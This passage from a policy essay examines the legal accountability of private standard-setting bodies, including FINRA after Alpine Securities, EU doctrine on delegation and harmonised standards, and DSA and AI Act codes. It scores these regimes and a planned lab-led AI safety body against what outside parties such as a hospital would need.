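FINRA seems to satisfy this rule, since the SEC can reject its rules and cancel its penalties. But *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) showed that the SEC's review can come too late. FINRA accused Alpine, a brokerage, of charging its customers excessive fees and misusing their money, and put the total taken at over $54.5 million, according to Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*. In 2022 FINRA sanctioned the firm and ordered it to stop. It later accused Alpine of breaking that order and began an expedited proceeding to expel it. Alpine would have had to close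 before the SEC considered the case, and a favourable ruling months later would probably not have revived the firm, because it would have had no customers left.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the government had a chance to review the decision, because Alpine was likely to win its argument that the chance for review must come first. One of the three judges, Justin Walker, wanted to halt the whole proceeding. He argued that power like FINRA's belongs to officials who are accountable to the nation, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024).

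The ruling covers only expedited proceedings that could end in expulsion, which is why Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling Continued Challenges to FINRA Authority* calls it relatively narrow. The court did not decide whether FINRA as a whole is constitutional, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. Alpine's remaining claims went back to the trial court. FINRA won another case in March 2026 on procedural grounds, though Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* reads that decision as a warning about the substance of the case.

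In July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, filed a brief in another challenge, the D.C. Circuit case *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The group argues that FINRA is a government agency with executive power, and that Congress could copy the model to rebuild independent agencies. If the courts agree, Congress may not be able to use FINRA's present structure, which the labs chose as the model for SAFA.

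According to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*, Alpine argued that FINRA is either a private body with too much government power or a government body whose officers were not properly appointed. A law that gave SAFA powers like FINRA's would be open to the same two arguments. Congress could address the one about private power by having an agency review SAFA's most serious decisions before they took effect.

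That answer creates a problem when the decision concerns a dangerous product. If SAFA refused to clear a model and the agency took six months to review the refusal, either the lab would lose half a year of sales or the hospital would be exposed to the model during the review. *Alpine* concerns the expulsion of a whole firm, so a court might well allow a temporary block on one model. Congress would still be wise to give the agency a short deadline for its review.

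The doctrine does not restrain SAFA as the labs now plan it, because it limits power that a legislature hands over and no legislature has handed SAFA any. American constitutional law therefore requires more supervision of FINRA, which the SEC already oversees, than of a private body with no supervisor. The doctrine also does little for outsiders. The customers whose money was at stake in *Alpine* were not parties, and the case's immediate effect was to keep the firm in business longer.

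### European courts and privately written standards

The European Court of Justice faced the same problem in a 1958 case about scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested its bill and won. The Court held that a European institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, not a wide discretion to make policy, and must be able to check how the other body uses them. The private bodies also were not bound by duties that applied to the High Authority itself, such as giving reasons for a decision.

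The Court has relaxed the Meroni doctrine a little since then. In 2014 it allowed the EU's financial markets authority to restrict short selling in emergencies, because the law set precise conditions and judges could review each restriction. That authority is a public agency, however, so the case gives only limited support for delegating similar powers to a private body. The codes under the DSA and the AI Act fit the doctrine because companies or experts supply the detail, while the Commission keeps the final judgement on whether a company has complied.

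Harmonised standards carry more legal weight than codes because following them creates a presumption of conformity. In two cases, the Court of Justice ruled on the consequences of a private text having that kind of effect.

In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a European standard for crushed stone, written by a private standards body, because the standard was part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard under a directive and published a reference to it in the EU's official journal, which gave the standard legal effects. The case arose after floors cracked in a Dublin youth centre. The builder, James Elliott Construction, had used stone from Irish Asphalt that contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and part of the dispute depended on the standard.

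If a standard is part of the law, people ought to be able to read it without paying. Standards bodies usually sell their texts, and copyright protects their income from sales. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in knowing the law overrode the reasons for refusing access. The case concerned documents held by the Commission, so the ruling did not require standards bodies to put their whole catalogues online for free.

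These rulings matter to the labs that want industry-led standards in the EU. If the labs' text became a harmonised standard, outsiders could demand to read it, and the Court could interpret it in a way the labs never intended.

Anyone can already read the codes for free, but challenging one directly is difficult. In 2018 Belgium failed to get a Commission recommendation on online gambling annulled because the recommendation was not binding. A challenge to a Commission opinion that endorses a code might well fail for the same reason. A national judge can still ask the Court of Justice about a non-binding EU text when a lawsuit depends on it, but a person who merely thinks a code is too weak usually has no lawsuit in which to raise the question.

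### The Commission as sponsor and judge

The European Commission promotes DSA codes, helps shape and assess them, and later decides whether signatories have obeyed the law. Interface lists this dual role of facilitator and enforcer among the limits on how well the codes work.

Regulators often write guidance on a law and then enforce that law, which isn't improper in itself. But the Commission must hold a public consultation before it issues guidelines under Article 35(3), and it issues them in its own name. A code carries its signatories' names, so if a citizen asks why it lacks a certain measure, the Commission can reply that the companies wrote it, and the companies can reply that the Commission found it good enough. Griffin similarly warns that the term "voluntary codes of conduct" may conceal executive authority over contested questions of speech.

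The double role could make the Commission either too lenient or too strict. Suppose it endorses a code, and two years later a platform that kept every commitment is found to have spread many election falsehoods. To fine the platform, the Commission would have to argue that a code it had approved was not enough. The law allows this, but the platform's lawyers would cite the approval, and some officials might want to avoid the embarrassment. On the other hand, a company that thinks a proposed commitment goes too far has to tell the authority that may soon investigate it.

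Few outsiders can correct the Commission. Griffin notes that other EU institutions have no mechanism for overseeing its DSA enforcement strategy. The European Parliament can question commissioners and dismiss the whole Commission, but dismissal is far too drastic for a dispute over one commitment in a code. Courts can annul a fine, but Griffin thinks they are better at correcting a clear violation of someone's rights than at supervising the direction of enforcement, and that lawsuits favour those who can afford them.

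Recital 103 of the DSA calls for codes to include mechanisms for independent evaluation and to clearly define the role of public authorities. One way to meet it would be to publish each draft with the Commission's comments and have people who took no part in the talks do the evaluation. This would probably be compatible with the Meroni doctrine, because the evaluator would only report and the Commission would still make the decision.

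### How outsiders missed the important meetings

When the Commission and four companies announced the hate speech code in May 2016, the digital-rights groups Access Now and EDRi left a forum that the Commission ran with the industry, saying they had been shut out of the negotiations. Griffin cites other critics who describe a "systematic exclusion" of civil society.

Both codes are older than the DSA, which made this problem worse. A small charity might reasonably have skipped the disinformation talks in 2021 because the code had no legal force, but four years later auditors were checking whether companies complied with it. Griffin argues that drafting a code before the legal framework is settled makes it harder for a wide range of people to take part. The Commission could fix this fairly easily by reopening an old code for comments before endorsing it, instead of confining the changes to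 technical amendments.

Exclusion may also have affected what the codes cover. The 2016 hate speech code took its definition of hate speech from an EU decision on racism, so it did not formally apply to hatred based on sexuality, gender or disability. Griffin finds this omission hard to justify. Governments had agreed on the narrow definition eight years earlier, so the companies did not invent it, but groups representing disabled or gay people would have had good reason to ask for a wider one.

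### Lawful speech without a vote

Interface considers it an advantage that codes can cover harmful but lawful content, including content with no clear legal definition. Critics object to this on free-speech grounds, arguing that an unelected body should not get companies to suppress statements that legislators have chosen to leave legal.

Suppose a blogger in Ghent falsely but legally claims that a common medicine causes infertility. A video platform has promised under the disinformation code to reduce the spread of such claims, so it changes its recommendation system, and her audience falls by 80%. If a statute had required the change, she could argue that the statute violated her freedom of expression, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows governments to limit only by law. But in this case the platform made a business decision, other companies and civil society groups agreed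 to the commitment, and the Commission only encouraged them.

Under the DSA, if the platform demotes one of the blogger's posts for breaking its rules, it has to tell her why, and she can appeal to the platform and then to an outside dispute body. But those rights apply to decisions about specific posts, so they don't clearly help her against a general change that lowers the reach of thousands of videos at once.

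American courts have struggled with similar cases. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it dismissed a lawsuit over the federal government's contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the particular restrictions they complained about. The companies had their own reasons to remove the posts. The blogger in Ghent would find it just as hard to prove that the Commission, rather than the platform, caused her to lose her audience.

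The objection is weaker on one point. Platforms rank lawful speech with or without a code, mostly in secret, and a code at least puts some of their methods in writing. Companies can also refuse, as Google did over fact-checking.

There is also a good argument for keeping governments at a distance from these decisions. Griffin cites scholars who prefer a mixture of private and public participants because direct state regulation of speech threatens free expression and media independence. But this argument supports codes only if governments actually keep their distance. When the Commission can hint that a company should sign, it can influence lawful speech without having to defend a rule in Parliament.

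### Scoring the four regimes

The scores below run from 0 to 3. A 0 means outsiders get nothing, or nobody has announced anything. A 1 means they get a little, a 2 means they get something substantial with serious gaps, and a 3 means they get what the hospital's head of security would need. These scores are judgements, and a reader could reasonably change several of them by a point.

| | See | Take part | Challenge | Force a change |
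|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA codes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AI Act code | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| California's SB 53 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAFA, as reported | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The DSA codes get a 2 for letting the public see the rules and the evidence, because anyone can read the commitments, the companies' reports and the audits. They fall short of a 3 because companies can remove confidential passages and the drafting process is opaque. SB 53 also gets a 2 for the documents it requires labs to publish, but it exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal models from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the companies. The AI Act's code is public, but most of the evidence goes only to the AI Office. Someone who trusts the AI Office to read that evidence carefully might give the code a 2. SAFA has published no draft standards, and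 most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources.

The AI Act's code gives outsiders the best chance to take part, because its independent drafters took outside comments, though the labs had better access than a hospital would get. Outsiders can join the DSA codes and sit on the task-force, but a platform can later drop a measure they fought for. California's legislature debated SB 53 in public, but each lab then writes its own framework without outsiders, and that framework contains the rules that matter most to the hospital. Three labs are designing SAFA, and even their competitors have no announced role.

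All three regimes do worst on the test of whether people can challenge a decision. Users can complain to a national regulator that a platform has broken the DSA, but not solely that a code's requirements are too weak. Under the AI Act, companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a danger. The hospital's head of security could write to the office or the panel, but neither would have to answer her. In California, a member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, but only the attorney general can sue a lab for breaking its framework. In all three regimes, she has no way to make anyone explain why a lab set its danger threshold where it did.

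Both EU codes score 2 on the last test because the European Commission can order a company to change and can fine it. But the Commission can't add a measure to a DSA code by itself, and it has not yet completed a case against a lab under the AI Act. SB 53 scores 1 because California can punish a lab for breaking its own framework but can't demand a stricter one.

California's legislators could pass a stricter law later, unless Congress stops them. OpenAI has proposed writing SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law and then overriding the states' own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The public would get the same protection across the country, but a state that discovered a new danger could no longer act first. In September a coalition of civil society groups instead asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states can exceed,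 in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition's plan is better for accountability because it leaves the public more than one legislature to appeal to.

SAFA's zeros are scores for a plan that its founders have barely explained, and the founders could raise some of them quickly. If SAFA published its drafts and a summary of its tests, and replied in writing to comments, it could score 2 on seeing and on taking part. An independent panel for outside complaints would raise its score on challenging decisions to 1. Its score on the last test would stay at 0 until a public authority had some power over SAFA, whatever its charter promised.

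Adding up the scores in each row would be a mistake. Under a regime that scores 3 for openness and 0 for forcing a change, the hospital could follow the danger in detail but do nothing about it.

### Who should decide how much risk others bear

The case for private standards rests partly on their results. Griffin uses a framework from the political scientist Vivien Schmidt, who distinguishes three sources of legitimacy: whether citizens have a say, whether the process is open and fair, and whether the outcome serves the public. A private body that scores poorly on the first two might still do well on the third. For example, most people have never voted on a wiring standard but are glad to have electricians write it.

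This case is stronger for AI because the technology changes quickly. By the time a legislature passes a cyber threshold, labs may have replaced the models it was written for. Borak reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made this argument too. Griffin also accepts that delegation is not inherently bad. Elected politicians do not always protect the public better, since they face lobbying from the same companies and sometimes do nothing for years.

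People can judge a regime by its results only if they can see the results in time. Faulty wiring causes many small fires, so the people who write wiring standards find out when a standard is wrong. The disasters that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent are rare, so a bad standard could look fine until a disaster happened.

No expert can make the whole decision on technical grounds. Suppose an extra safety test would cost a lab €100 million in delay and reduce the chance of a major attack on hospitals by one percentage point. The attack would cost the public €50 billion and the lab €2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers.

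| Who counts the cost | Expected saving from the test | Worth €100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab alone | 1% of €2 billion = €20 million | No |
| The public alone | 1% of €50 billion = €500 million | Yes |
| Both together | €520 million | Yes |

The lab would pay for the test and the hospital would get most of the benefit, so they could still disagree about it even if better science led them to agree on every probability here.

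An impartial expert who counted everyone's losses would not be enough either. If the test cost €600 million instead, its cost would outweigh its benefits. But the hospital's patients may get little from a slightly better model, and nobody asked them whether they would accept the extra danger so that others could have the model two months earlier. Whether that is fair is a moral and political question, on which an expert's view deserves no more weight than a patient's.

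The civil society groups that wrote to the Senate want the government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory safety standards, with compulsory independent audits. They go too far in claiming that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into what the models can do, since the labs' own disclosures and METR's reviews have provided some. They also don't explain where the government would find people to write such standards. But they are right that the government should have the final word on risks to people outside the industry.

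A regime can combine the two positions by having a public body decide how much risk is tolerable and experts design the tests. Griffin considers this division appropriate for codes when legislation sets the broad goals. It would improve on the AI Act's code, under which each lab first sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Setting a limit is never completely separate from deciding how to test for it, as one of the standards that Public.Resource.Org requested shows. EU law limits how much nickel a coated bracelet may release onto the skin over two years of normal use, and the standard sets out how a laboratory should simulate that wear. If it used a gentler method, more bracelets would pass and more people would get rashes, even though the legal limit stayed the same. Similarly, how hard an AI lab attacks its own model affects whether it declares the model safe, so the public body that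 sets the limit also needs enough experts of its own to question the test.
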